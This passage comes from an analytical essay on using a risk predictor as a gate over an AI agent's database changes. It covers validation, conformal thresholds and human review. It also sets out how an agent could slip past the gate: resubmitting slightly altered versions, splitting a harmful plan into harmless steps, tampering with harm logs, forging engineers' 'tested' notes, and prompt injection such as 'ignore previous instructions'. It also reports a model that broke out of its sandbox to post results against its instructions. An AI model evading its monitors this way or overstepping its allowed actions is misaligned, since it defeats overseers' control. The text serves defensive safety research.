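The most direct check is to leave a whole type of change out of the training data and then test the predictor on it. Developers usually test on a random sample of their data, but the firm's would contain the same kinds of address corrections and merges as the training data, so a good result would be little evidence that the predictor works on new kinds of change. The firm should instead remove, for example, every merge that involves an outside company, train the predictor on the rest, and compare its estimates for the removed merges with what happened.

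It could repeat this for each of 40 types of change. If the predictor badly underestimated the risk for four of them, the firm might expect a similar failure for about one new type in ten. This assumes the new types are a random draw from the same pool as the old ones. They probably aren't, since the firm may have avoided the riskier-looking types until now.

Real harm events are too rare for most of these comparisons. The firm could use recoverable errors instead, or plant faults in copies of the database and count how many the predictor detects. The 2026 rules on training allow the firm to choose between versions of the predictor using results from a fixed set of past data.

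Some tests need no harm events. Bengio and colleagues (2026) recommend checking whether the predictor's answers respect contradiction and entailment. For example, a merge can't be more likely to destroy a record within 30 days than within 60, or more likely to destroy a record than to destroy or expose it. If the answers break these rules more often for merges across two countries than for ordinary merges, the cross-country merges are probably unlike the predictor's data. A predictor can pass all these tests and still be wrong, because estimates that are all a hundred times too low can be consistent with each other.

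Another option is to train several predictors from different random starting points and compare their estimates. For the merge from the acquired shop, five predictors might give 0.0004, 0.0009, 0.0007, 0.03 and 0.0006. The 0.03 may reflect the theory about the deleting script. The median, 0.0007, is below a threshold of 0.001 and would let the merge through, so the gate should stop the merge when the estimates disagree like this instead of following the majority.

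Disagreement between networks mainly reveals errors of the first kind. If the data contain no trace of the script, five networks trained toward the same posterior will all give the same low estimate. The firm gains more from comparing predictors trained on different data, such as one trained on other firms' takeovers. It could also check how much the predictions of the theories within one predictor differ, which the cautious bound uses.

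The firm could also add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, such as a separate model that measures how closely a proposed change resembles those in the training data. It would catch the first merge across two countries, but it would also stop harmless changes, such as an address in a new format. And it would miss dangerous changes that look familiar. If the vendor updated the merging software overnight, today's merge command may be identical to 500 earlier ones, and the detector can respond to the update only if the context includes the software version.

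### Conformal methods

The tests above can expose a bad predictor, but they give no guarantee. Conformal methods give a guarantee without assuming the predictor is accurate. They use its estimates only to rank changes, and they set the threshold from past cases.

Suppose the firm has records of ten harmful changes. It sets the gate's threshold at the lowest estimate the predictor gave any of the ten, so the gate blocks anything with an estimate at least that high. If an eleventh harmful change comes from the same source as the other ten, each of the eleven is equally likely to have the lowest estimate. The gate misses the new change only if that change's estimate is lower than all the others, which has a probability of at most 1/11, or about 9 percent.

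With n harmful changes on record, the limit is 1/(n + 1). To bring it down to 1 percent, the firm needs 99 harmful changes on record, which would take almost ten years to collect at ten a year. A poor predictor doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it can make the gate block many more harmless changes. If one of the ten harmful changes had a very low estimate, the threshold will be so low that the gate also blocks thousands of harmless ones.

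The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases could swap places without changing the probabilities. An autonomy expansion breaks this condition. Suppose a fifth of the harmful changes after the expansion are of a type that isn't among the ten, while the rest resemble them. The gate might miss every harmful change of the new type, so the limit on missed changes rises from 9 percent to

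0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.27.

Statisticians can correct for some shifts by reweighting the old cases. For example, if merges become three times as common among harmful changes, each old merge gets more weight. This works only for types of change that appear in the old cases.

Other versions adjust the threshold after each mistake, which keeps the long-run error rate near its target even when conditions change. They suit a forecaster of electricity demand, who makes a small error every day and can correct it the next. They suit the firm less well, because its gate would become stricter only after it had lost customer records.

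Even without a shift, the 9 percent is an average over all harmful changes, so the gate could catch every harmful bulk deletion and miss most harmful merges. The firm could compute a separate threshold for each type of change, but it would need enough harmful examples of each type.

### Handing the case to a person

When these checks raise doubts, the gate can send the change to a person. The decision is then how much human approval to keep, rather than whether to drop it. If the checks flag 2 percent of changes, the reviewer sees 200 a year instead of 10,000.

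Some theory supports this approach. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe an idealized agent that plans for the worst case among the world models it finds plausible and can defer to a mentor. If one of its models is correct and the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never cause an unprecedented kind of event. The chance that it defers falls to zero over time, and it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The agent could not run on a real computer, and neither could the imitation learner that Cohen and Hutter later studied with Neel Nanda.

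Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell drop the Bayesian framework in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). In each round, their agent's action has some chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake, and the agent tries to keep the product of these chances high while asking a mentor a limited number of questions. They prove that, in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

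Suppose an agent encounters 30 new types of change, each with a 3 percent chance of being ruinous, and knowing whether one type is ruinous doesn't help predict whether the others are. If the agent never asks before acting, the chance of at least one disaster is about 60 percent. It can avoid this risk only by asking about every type, and if new types keep appearing, it can never stop asking.

Plaut and colleagues also show that the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor can fall toward zero without a loss of safety, if the agent can apply what it learns to similar cases and the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Whether the firm could ever stop asking depends on whether these conditions hold. Changes to a stable database probably follow learnable patterns, but a firm that buys a new company every year will keep meeting systems that don't resemble its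 old ones.

The theory also assumes that the mentor knows what is safe. The firm's reviewer may have no more information about the undocumented script than the predictor has. In that case the referral helps little unless the reviewer investigates, for example by searching the shop's server for scheduled jobs. The firm should add the results of that search to the training data for the next version of the predictor, so that the next takeover is more like the data.

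### How well current models judge an agent's actions

Bengio's predictor doesn't exist yet, but researchers have tested ordinary language models as gates. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests them with agents that operate a desktop computer. The user's instructions in these tests are harmless, and any harm comes from how the agent carries them out.

The first part of the benchmark has 324 proposed actions. For each one, the model sees the user's instruction, a screenshot, a structured description of the screen and the proposed action, and must label the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. People given the same information had judged 80 of the actions allowed, 116 unrelated and 128 unsafe.

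Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 79.9 percent of labels correct. Of the actions it would have let through, about 24 percent should have been blocked. It made no mistakes on actions from unmodified tasks. The 58 actions from tasks with an added hazard were much harder for every model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled only 43.1 percent of them correctly. Since 31 of the 58 should have been allowed, a gate that let everything through would have scored 53 percent.

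DeAction, a guardrail, reached 84 percent accuracy on the benchmark introduced with it, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its underlying model. On OSGuard, a benchmark from different researchers, the same system reached 58 percent accuracy and recognized only 21 percent of the unsafe actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a plain prompt recognized 48 percent. The two benchmarks define their labels differently, which may explain part of the drop, but a firm that had relied on the first result would have badly overestimated its protection.

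In the second part, an agent carried out 45 complete tasks. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan kept the original instructions and changed only the computer's contents. For example, a user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, and the browser's history now also contains visits to other sites. The agent can delete just the YouTube entries or take the easier route and delete everything. A program checks afterwards whether the other entries are still there.

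Without a gate, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview as a gate, which could explain a rejection to the agent and let it try again up to twice, the agent still completed 28 tasks safely but only 15 unsafely. The gate turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had succeeded without it. With so few tasks, a difference of two could easily be chance. All the models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

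These gates output labels, so nobody can compare their answers with a threshold such as 0.001 or check whether they are calibrated. Their benchmark results are also hard to apply to the firm. The published scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro Preview labelled as unsafe about 69 percent of the unsafe actions and roughly 9 percent of the others. In the benchmark, where 40 percent of the actions are unsafe, 84 percent of its "unsafe" labels are correct. If only ten of the firm's 10,000 changes are harmful, the same error rates would produce about seven correct warnings and more than 850 false ones, so fewer than 1 percent of the warnings would be correct.

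A language model can also give probabilities, but its training affects how reliable they are. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the model was close to calibrated on multiple-choice questions before it was trained to produce the answers people prefer, and clearly less calibrated afterwards. This fits Bengio's argument for a different kind of training. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues specified that their predictor should not start from an existing language model, though they thought an experiment that started from one could provide useful evidence.

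Multiple-choice questions and most forecasting tests are of little use for checking how well a predictor estimates risks as small as 0.1 percent. Forecasting tests typically contain only a few hundred or a few thousand questions, about events that are reasonably likely to happen. A simulated computer like the one in OSGuard would work better. Because a program checks the outcome, researchers could run the same kind of risky action 100,000 times under slightly different conditions and compare how often it caused harm with the probability the predictor gave beforehand. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, they would see about 100 cases of harm, enough to clearly distinguish that rate from 0.3 percent.

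## Attacks on the gate and a predictor that misreports harm

An agent can get a harmful change past the gate just by trying repeatedly, even if it isn't hostile. Suppose a merge has a 1 percent chance of causing harm and the threshold C is 0.1 percent. In log-odds, the risk is about −4.6 and the threshold about −6.9, so the merge passes only if the predictor's estimate is at least 2.3 units too low. If the predictor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, its odds are within a factor of three of the right ones most of the time, but the merge still passes about 1 percent of the time.

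Suppose the agent responds to each block by changing the batch size or the order of the steps. These edits don't change the real risk, but each one slightly changes the predictor's input and so produces a new error. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 versions passes is about 65 percent.

### Selection without intent

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect for anyone who chooses among options by their estimated value. The chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated. In the paper's simplest example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate then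 averages 0.85.

With the gate, the agent ends up choosing the version with a low harm estimate. For the merge with a 1 percent chance of harm, the lowest of 100 estimates is on average 2.5 log-odds units too low, which corresponds to a harm probability of 0.08 percent. If that version runs, the firm's log will show about one-twelfth of the real risk.

The effect weakens as the options' true values move apart. Smith and Winkler found this, and the finding held after they corrected some of their simulated figures in 2007. So if a blocked agent splits the merge into small batches that the firm can undo, a lower estimate of harm probably reflects a lower risk.

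Smith and Winkler correct for the curse with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, notes that its author used the same approach in an article published a year after theirs. The method treats the options as members of a group and moves each estimate toward the group's average. Estimates move further when error accounts for more of the variation between them. If error accounts for half the variation, each estimate moves halfway. In a group of merges with a typical risk of 1 percent, moving an estimate of 0.08 percent halfway on a logarithmic scale would raise it to about 0.3 percent, and the gate would block the merge.

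An exact posterior already includes this correction. Among changes to which it assigns a 0.08 percent chance of harm, about 0.08 percent cause harm, however many other versions the agent discarded. The curse comes from the gap between the trained network and the posterior. The one exception is when the agent has seen something that the context c leaves out, such as a warning on the acquired shop's server. Its choice of merge can then depend on that information, and even an exact posterior can be too low for the merges it picks.

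### Limiting the attempts

The firm can make the threshold stricter as the number of attempts grows. The table uses the same 1 percent merge and the same independent errors.

| Versions submitted | Chance that at least one passes with C = 0.1% | Threshold that holds this chance at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.046% |
| 100 | 65% | 0.025% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.014% |

The threshold falls only sevenfold over a thousand attempts because a bell curve makes very large errors extremely rare. They may be more common in a neural network. If the predictor returns almost zero for one dangerous version out of 1,000, no practical threshold will catch that version. An agent then has a 10 percent chance of finding such a version in 100 attempts and a 63 percent chance in 1,000.

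A firm therefore also needs to limit the number of attempts. With three attempts per merge, the chance of success in the original example is about 3 percent. The firm should count attempts by the records affected and the intended result, because an agent could otherwise reset the count by replacing a merge with an export and an import.

Rejected versions are also evidence about the next version's risk. If 100 versions carry the same risk, the average of their log-odds estimates is off by only about 0.1 units, which puts the risk between 0.9 and 1.1 percent. A gate that records and averages the estimates would therefore get a nearly exact answer from the same attempts that defeat a gate without a record. The predictor can't keep this record itself because Bengio and colleagues (2026) require it to be stateless, meaning that its answer depends only on the current query. The code around it has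 to store the earlier attempts and add them to the context.

Both calculations change if the errors are correlated, as they probably are for near-copies of one merge. If half the variance of the error is shared by all versions, the chance that at least one of 100 versions passes falls from 65 percent to about 24 percent. But the shared part doesn't average out, so the firm also learns less from the stored estimates.

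Counting rejections too heavily against an agent would penalize it for fixing a real fault. In the OSGuard tests, a gate that explained its rejections and allowed two more tries turned one unsafe run into a safe one. The firm could require the agent to state what it changed after each rejection, and send the case to the reviewer if the new version doesn't change what caused the harm estimate.

None of this helps if the search takes place during the agent's training. If developers train the agent with the gate in place and reward it for finished changes, training may run through millions of attempts and reinforce whatever passes the gate. In the Bayesian oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues say that ensuring the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator is an open problem. They point out that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are constructed to cause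 an error. Developers could train the agent with a different predictor from the one they deploy, but two predictors trained on similar data may share some loopholes.

### A harmful plan in harmless steps

An agent can also reach a harmful result through changes that each look harmless. For example, it might shorten how long the firm keeps backups, move a customer table into the archive a month later, and then delete the archive as outdated. The first two changes destroy nothing, but the deletion permanently destroys the table because no backup remains.

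The predictor can give the deletion a high harm probability if the context lists the earlier changes. Without them, a request to delete an old archive looks routine. The context has to include changes by every agent with access to the database, since three agents could each make one of the changes.

A plan that spreads its risk over many steps is harder to stop, because every step can stay below the limit α, as with the ten changes that each multiplied the odds of harm by 1.5. The firm therefore also needs an absolute threshold or a yearly risk budget. Both work only if the predictor's estimates are correct.

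A good predictor could flag the first step, because the probability of harm after a change covers everything that may follow, including what the agent does next. If 2 percent of agents that shorten the backup period go on to destroy a table, the first change has a harm probability of about 0.02, and the gate should block it. However, the estimate may also assume that the gate will block the later deletion, which makes the first change look safe again. That estimate is right only if the gate will in fact block the deletion. If the firm later loosens the gate or stops supplying the full history, changes approved under the old rules may become dangerous.

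### Interference with the record of harm

The predictor learns what causes harm from the firm's records, so a change that corrupts the records also corrupts what the predictor learns. In the oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues compare two theories that agree about everything except the meaning of H. Under the occurrence theory, H is true when harm has occurred, while under the recording theory, H is true when the records show that harm has occurred. As long as the records are correct, both theories make the same predictions, so their relative odds stay at their prior value no matter how much data the predictor gets.

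The two theories give different estimates for a change that causes harm and hides it. Suppose a change would delete 200 customer records and also stop the script that counts missing ones. The occurrence theory gives H a probability of 0.9, and the recording theory gives it 0.0001. With equal weights, the average is 0.45 and the gate blocks the change. But the prior gives more weight to theories with shorter descriptions, and "the value in this column" may be much shorter to describe than "what happened to the customers". If the occurrence theory has a weight of only 0.0005, the average is 0.00055, which is below a threshold of 0.001, so the gate allows the change.

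Once the log stops recording harm accurately, the evidence starts to favour the wrong theory. Suppose the change runs and the customers' records disappear, but the log shows no loss. The recording theory predicted that log entry with near certainty, while the occurrence theory gave it a probability of 0.1. One such event shifts the odds tenfold toward the recording theory, and three shift them a thousandfold. The guarantee that the true theory rarely loses much weight doesn't cover false entries, because it assumes that the data come from the true theory.

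Bengio and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the cautious bound and has to work before the first failure. If the cutoff κ is small enough, both theories will very probably still be in the plausible set when the first opportunity for tampering arises. If the occurrence theory also counts tampering as harm, the bound is high for any change that the theory predicts will corrupt the records, and the gate blocks it. An AI system that avoids every first instance of tampering never produces the false entries that would push the occurrence theory out of the set.

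The firm can support this by adding to H any change that alters, disables or deletes the records used to decide whether harm occurred. This addition isn't enough with an averaged estimate, because under the recording theory well-hidden tampering doesn't count as harm either. A small κ still makes the gate block a lot of harmless work.

Logging can also fail without any change that the gate could block, for example when a disk fills up. A second copy of the log on a server that the agent can't reach would let the firm spot missing records and leave the affected weeks out of the training data. The wording of the counting script's output in the data also matters. "The script reported no missing records" can be true even if the script is broken, but "no records were missing" may then be false. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues reserved the second, factual form for direct measurements, computed results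 and proven statements. If the agent could switch off the script, its count is a doubtful measurement, and the firm would do better to treat it as a claim.

### Misleading text and poisoned data

Ordinary language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text inside a document acts as an instruction to the model. The 2026 design has a partial defence, because the predictor receives each document as a record that somebody wrote certain words. If a customer's comment field contains "ignore previous instructions", the predictor receives that phrase as a fact about what the field contains rather than as an instruction to follow.

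The words can still count as evidence, and someone can exploit that. Suppose the firm's engineers write "tested" on 90 percent of sound merges and 30 percent of faulty ones. Their note should then divide the odds of a fault by three. If every fault causes harm, a risk of 1 percent falls to about 0.3 percent. But if the agent writes "tested" on every merge, its note is no evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 1 percent.

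The defence therefore depends on knowing who wrote the note. An agent that could post under an engineer's name would get the threefold reduction, and three such notes would bring the estimate down to 0.04 percent if the predictor treated them as independent. The firm can reduce this risk by taking authors' names from the login system and giving the predictor a description of each change drawn from the database, so that the agent doesn't supply its own evidence.

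Similar reasoning applies to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants records in the training data. Suppose fifty forum posts claim that a script is harmless. The script may be harmless, or one person may have written all fifty posts. Incident reports from firms that ran the script would make the second explanation more likely. A predictor that learned to imitate the posts would repeat their claim.

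Bengio and colleagues expect only partial protection from all this, and their guarantees don't cover adversarial queries or prompt injection. The remaining dangers they name are attacks that systematically distort the training data and attacks on the contextualizer, the program that turns raw text into attributed statements. If an attacker can make the contextualizer store a claim as a fact, the predictor no longer accounts for other explanations of why someone made it.

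A dataset can mislead a predictor even if every statement in it is true. Suppose the firm has logged 500 merges, of which five caused harm, and an employee quietly removes those five. An estimate of the harm rate that adds one imaginary harmful merge and one imaginary harmless merge to the counts then falls from 1.2 to 0.2 percent. The 2026 framework includes variables that represent which statements enter the dataset, so a predictor could in principle detect the gap, for instance from missing serial numbers. But Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has chosen the data to bring about a particular effect. They think such a selection would be difficult to make and very unlikely to arise by accident. Their view is plausible for a dataset drawn from much of human writing, but much less so for one firm's log.

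### Whether a filter can judge a stronger system

If the agent is more capable than the predictor, fixing individual loopholes may not be enough to secure the gate. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. They also describe cases in which no efficient filter can recognize harmful outputs, even if it runs for longer than the model. Both results assume the existence of time-lock puzzles, which nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. Cryptographers commonly make assumptions of this kind, but nobody has proved them.

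Ball and colleagues name Scientist AI in arguing that a predictor weaker than the agent can't reliably block everything harmful. Bengio and colleagues accept that the predictor must match the agent's intelligence. Ball and colleagues ask why, in that case, anyone would use the untrusted agent, since the predictor would have similar abilities, probably at a similar cost.

Defenders can answer that the theorems prove such models exist but leave open whether ordinary training ever produces one. Ball and colleagues concede that their models are contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts through a flaw that had seemed theoretical. The agent's origin therefore matters to the firm, because a gate is not enough for an agent whose developer might have built in hidden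 behaviour.

The results also apply only to filters that can't see the model's internal workings, so they don't cover a gate that can see the agent's. The result for prompts also assumes that the filter accepts nearly all innocent prompts and that these vary a lot. A gate can instead block whatever it can't interpret. The firm could restrict the agent to a short list of commands with fixed fields, which leave much less room for a hidden meaning than free text or program code.

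Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. For example, the firm can run a merge on a copy of the database and count the missing records without understanding how the agent arrived at it. This kind of check works less well for disclosure.

One reason to keep the untrusted agent is that a program that used the predictor to search for good merges would itself be an agent. Another is that checking can take less work than searching. An agent may try hundreds of rules for matching customers before it proposes one, and the predictor has to assess only the proposal. This second reason is weaker where the harm is subtle, because checking may then take as much work as searching.

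In 2026, Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs into code that people can inspect, and let the predictor gate it. This code can call an untrusted agent but doesn't have to. The firm has to use an existing agent for now, but if the predictor becomes as capable as Bengio and colleagues hope, Ball and colleagues' question will be a good reason to replace the agent and keep the gate.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

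The predictor itself might also consistently understate harm in a way that helps bring about some outcome. It could still answer nearly every other question well, so ordinary accuracy tests might not reveal the problem. Bengio and colleagues try to make training unlikely to produce such a predictor.

The main requirement is consequence invariance, the rule that training must not reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. One drawback is that the predictor can learn from the results of its own deployment only in a later training run. The formal version uses pairs of futures that are equally likely under the prior. If two predictors differ only in that these futures are swapped, any training update to one must be as probable as the matching update to the other.

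In a small example from the paper, a marker starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time. The published forecast influences the direction, so a predictor could steer the marker toward +5 by choosing its forecasts. A mirror-image predictor would steer it toward −5. Consequence-invariant training can't favour either predictor, and a predictor that is itself consequence-invariant can't steer toward +5 from every side. But consequence invariance does allow steering toward zero, because that behaviour is its own mirror image.

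That exception matters for harm because losing a customer's record and keeping it have very different probabilities, so exchanging them doesn't preserve the prior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the exchanges are usually complex and can't simply swap an event for its opposite. They also say that the requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour and that its exact relation to the informal rule needs more work. In their safety argument, the requirement only removes any direct signal that would guide training toward dangerous predictors, and training could still produce one by chance.

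### The bound on dangerous predictors

Theorem 5.26 bounds that chance. It counts a predictor as dangerous if deploying it behind the gate would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, the limit for the whole deployment, compared with always answering "no prediction". Here the exact posterior supplies the probability of H. The bound is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

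Bengio and colleagues define the two factors by grouping all possible predictors into narrow bands by loss, a measure of how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks still have random starting values. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises the share of dangerous predictors within a band.

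Suppose that in each band, at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous before training, and that training raises this share at most a thousandfold. Then at most one trained predictor in a million is dangerous in each band. Every trained predictor belongs to some band, so the overall chance that a trained predictor is dangerous is also at most one in a million. This proof applies at every step of training, even when the predictor is still far from the posterior. The hard part is showing that the initial share and the increase from training are both small.

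Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because the harms they consider require many errors that fit together. In one example, the gate protects users of a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users takes about 100 wrong safety judgments per user. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the error rate illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

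It is also very unrealistic to assume that a neural network's errors are independent, because it tends to answer similar questions in similar ways. A single flaw, such as rating every warm and reassuring reply as safe, could produce all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 1,000 in some band has that flaw, R_shell is at least 0.001, however many separate errors the harm requires.

An appendix to the paper shows how much depends on this. In its simplest case, a predictor's error points in a random direction in a space of d dimensions, and m of these dimensions matter for the harm. On average, a share m/d of the squared error falls into the m harmful dimensions. If a predictor is dangerous once that share reaches v, and v is above the average, the probability is at most

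exp(−(d/2) × D), where D = v ln(v/b) + (1−v) ln((1−v)/(1−b)) and b = m/d.

With a million dimensions, 10,000 of them harmful, the average share is 1 percent, and the probability that it reaches 2 percent is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. If the network's errors vary in only 100 independent ways, one of them harmful, the average is still 1 percent, but the upper limit on the probability of reaching 2 percent rises to 82 percent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that high shares can stop being rare if harmful errors line up with the directions in which predictors of similar loss vary most. Nobody has measured whether they do in a network of this kind.

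The argument for a small C_bad is that training favours predictors close to the posterior, so it can concentrate on dangerous ones only if something that influences training, such as the slope of the loss, happened to be correlated with danger. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for such correlations among predictors of similar loss. They also require training to give a minimum weight to the questions the gate uses, so that errors on them raise the loss.

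Still, some accidental correlation between errors seems likely. A network with limited capacity reduces its loss most by answering common questions well, and dangerous situations are rare. If it gives low harm estimates to everything unusual, its errors in those situations will all be underestimates, even if it has no goal of misreporting harm. The minimum weight on safety questions reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it, because some safety questions are also much rarer than others.

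### A hidden goal inside the network

Some researchers worry that training could produce an inner optimizer, a process inside the network that pursues a goal of its own without having been rewarded for it. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process could cause the harms they consider only by shifting many safety estimates in a coordinated way. The theorem would then classify the predictor as dangerous, whatever caused its errors.

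They describe two further obstacles to such a process. The predictor keeps no memory between queries, so a strategy lasting weeks would have to rely entirely on information in the queries. And when the predictor reasons through statements that the Explainer proposes, their probabilities have to be consistent with one another, so a false story makes some of them less accurate. But they concede that the network may contain beliefs that never appear in words. The lack of memory also gives less protection in practice, because the firm has to put the history back into each query to defend against repeated attempts and plans split into parts.

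### What the bound can't establish

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad for a real system. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors within a narrow band of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none. For example, if the firm sampled 1,000 predictors at random from a band and found no dangerous ones, it could be 95 percent confident only that the dangerous share of that band was below about 0.3 percent. Multiplying that share by a C_bad of 1,000 gives a bound of 3, which is too high to rule anything out.

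Even that test would be hard to run. Random networks almost never reach the low losses of trained ones, so the relevant bands are difficult to sample. Whether a predictor is dangerous also depends on the exact posterior, which nobody can compute, so researchers would have to use a measurable substitute.

The paper offers a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and deployment with a gate using the predictor becomes as safe as deployment with one using the posterior. This result requires the posterior's gate to keep the whole deployment within A_safe, and it does not guarantee safety when the predictor has had only finite training.

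The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as approving the merge that triggers the undocumented script. It doesn't rule out misuse either, because a person could ask an accurate predictor which change would do the most damage and then make it.

The theorem also doesn't cover harms that a single error can cause, such as the firm's H. Suppose ten of the year's merges are dangerous, and 1 percent of the predictors in a band would underestimate the harm from any given one. If these errors are independent, about 10 percent of the predictors would let at least one dangerous merge through. With R_shell at 0.1, the bound is useless once C_bad reaches 10. The theorem is better suited to events such as the loss of a tenth of all customer records through hundreds of merges that the gate approved one by one.

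## Deciding whether to widen an agent's autonomy

To decide whether to drop the approval step, the firm has to compare two versions of the coming year. In one, each change runs as soon as the gate passes it. In the other, a person also approves each change. Let H_year be the event that at least one of the year's changes causes harm. In log-odds, the comparison is

logit Q(H_year | c, do(drop approval)) − logit Q(H_year | c, do(keep approval)).

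The gate stays on in both versions. The context c describes the agent, the database, the gate's settings and the reviewer's past decisions. If the predicted chance of harm is 0.2 percent with approval and 0.7 percent without it, the excess is about 1.26 in log-odds. A yearly risk budget of 1 percent would still cover the 0.7 percent.

The firm could instead add up harm estimates for single changes, but the sum can be much too high. Suppose the predictor estimates a 1 percent chance of a bug that would ruin one address correction in 1,000. Each correction has a harm probability of one in 100,000, and 9,900 of them add up to 9.9 percent. But all of that harm depends on the same bug, so the chance of at least one harm event in the year is only about 1 percent. The sum can also be too low, because it includes only the changes the firm expects the agent to make.

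### Forecasting the agent, the gate and the reviewer

The firm's log can't show how the agent behaves without approval, because the agent has never worked that way. Suppose the predictor considers two theories. In the first, the agent makes the same proposals whether or not anyone reviews them. In the second, it takes more risks once nobody refuses its changes, and the chance of harm over the year is 20 percent. Both theories fit the existing log equally well. If the second has a probability of 5 percent, it adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk, which uses up the whole risk budget.

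Agents sometimes behave differently when they have more freedom. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but this one often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them to a public code repository. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its results to the repository.

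The predictor also has to forecast its own mistakes, because nobody can compute the exact posterior to check its estimates against. If it overlooks the old script that deletes order histories when it assesses the merge, it will probably overlook the script again when it assesses the year. Test results in its context can help. If the predictor missed eight of 100 faults that the firm planted in copies of the database, it can forecast that it will miss a similar share of similar faults next year, even though it can't identify which ones.

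The last unknown is how carefully people will check an agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, traditionally asked users for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

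The study also tested auto mode, an automatic check that replaces most of the requests. It blocked 89.0 percent of the same commands. Also blocking the commands that only the testers caught would have raised that to just 89.6 percent.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than the firm's reviewer. But real users also approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, though Anthropic suspects that many users approve them by reflex. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code shows them. The firm's reviewer, who sees about 40 changes per working day, might therefore do more good by reviewing a plan for the week's merges.

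How much risk the firm adds by dropping approval depends heavily on how attentive the reviewer is. Suppose the agent proposes ten harmful changes a year, the gate catches 90 percent of them, and the reviewer's errors are independent of the gate's. Without approval, the firm should expect one harm event a year. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of harmful changes would reduce that to 0.2, but one who catches 5 percent would reduce it only to 0.95, so dropping approval would add little risk in the second case.

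Both arrangements far exceed the 1 percent budget. With ten harmful proposals a year and no reviewer, the gate could miss at most one in 1,000 to stay within it. The firm should therefore also consider improving the reviews or narrowing what the agent may propose.

### How much of this test is published

The closest definition is Bengio and colleagues' A_safe, a limit for a whole deployment, but its baseline for the firm would be an idle agent. Using the present arrangement as the baseline instead adapts their definition to a standing permission. The staged procedure described below is also an adaptation, and it is untested.

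With the new baseline, expansions can compound just as single changes can. Five expansions that each raise the yearly probability of harm by 50% together multiply it by about 7.6. The firm should therefore also compare each expansion with the original arrangement and check the total risk against the budget.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) discuss how the predictor could help developers design safer agents by assessing an agent's policy during training, suggesting safer modifications and generating difficult test cases. They suspect that strong guarantees for a general agent would also require constraints on how developers build the agent. As a starting point, they suggest turning the predictor into an agent and placing gates around it. Feeding the predictor's answers and new observations into its next query would give it the memory it otherwise lacks.

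They also ask whether an agent more intelligent than people can be safe at all, and whether researchers could have strong assurances at each step towards building one. They would use the predictor for this research because an untrusted agent might propose code with hidden back doors. They leave both questions for further research and don't give a test for granting an agent more freedom. In 2026, they still listed safety cases for agents built around the predictor as future work.

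In the 2026 paper, the code around the predictor must make its choices by explicit criteria that people can audit. This requirement does apply directly to the firm's decision. To follow it, the firm has to write down its rule for expanding an agent's autonomy before it sees the estimate.

### Levels of autonomy and who grants them

Engineers have long used scales to describe how much a machine does on its own. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and notes that the levels of driving automation now guide regulation and industry practice.

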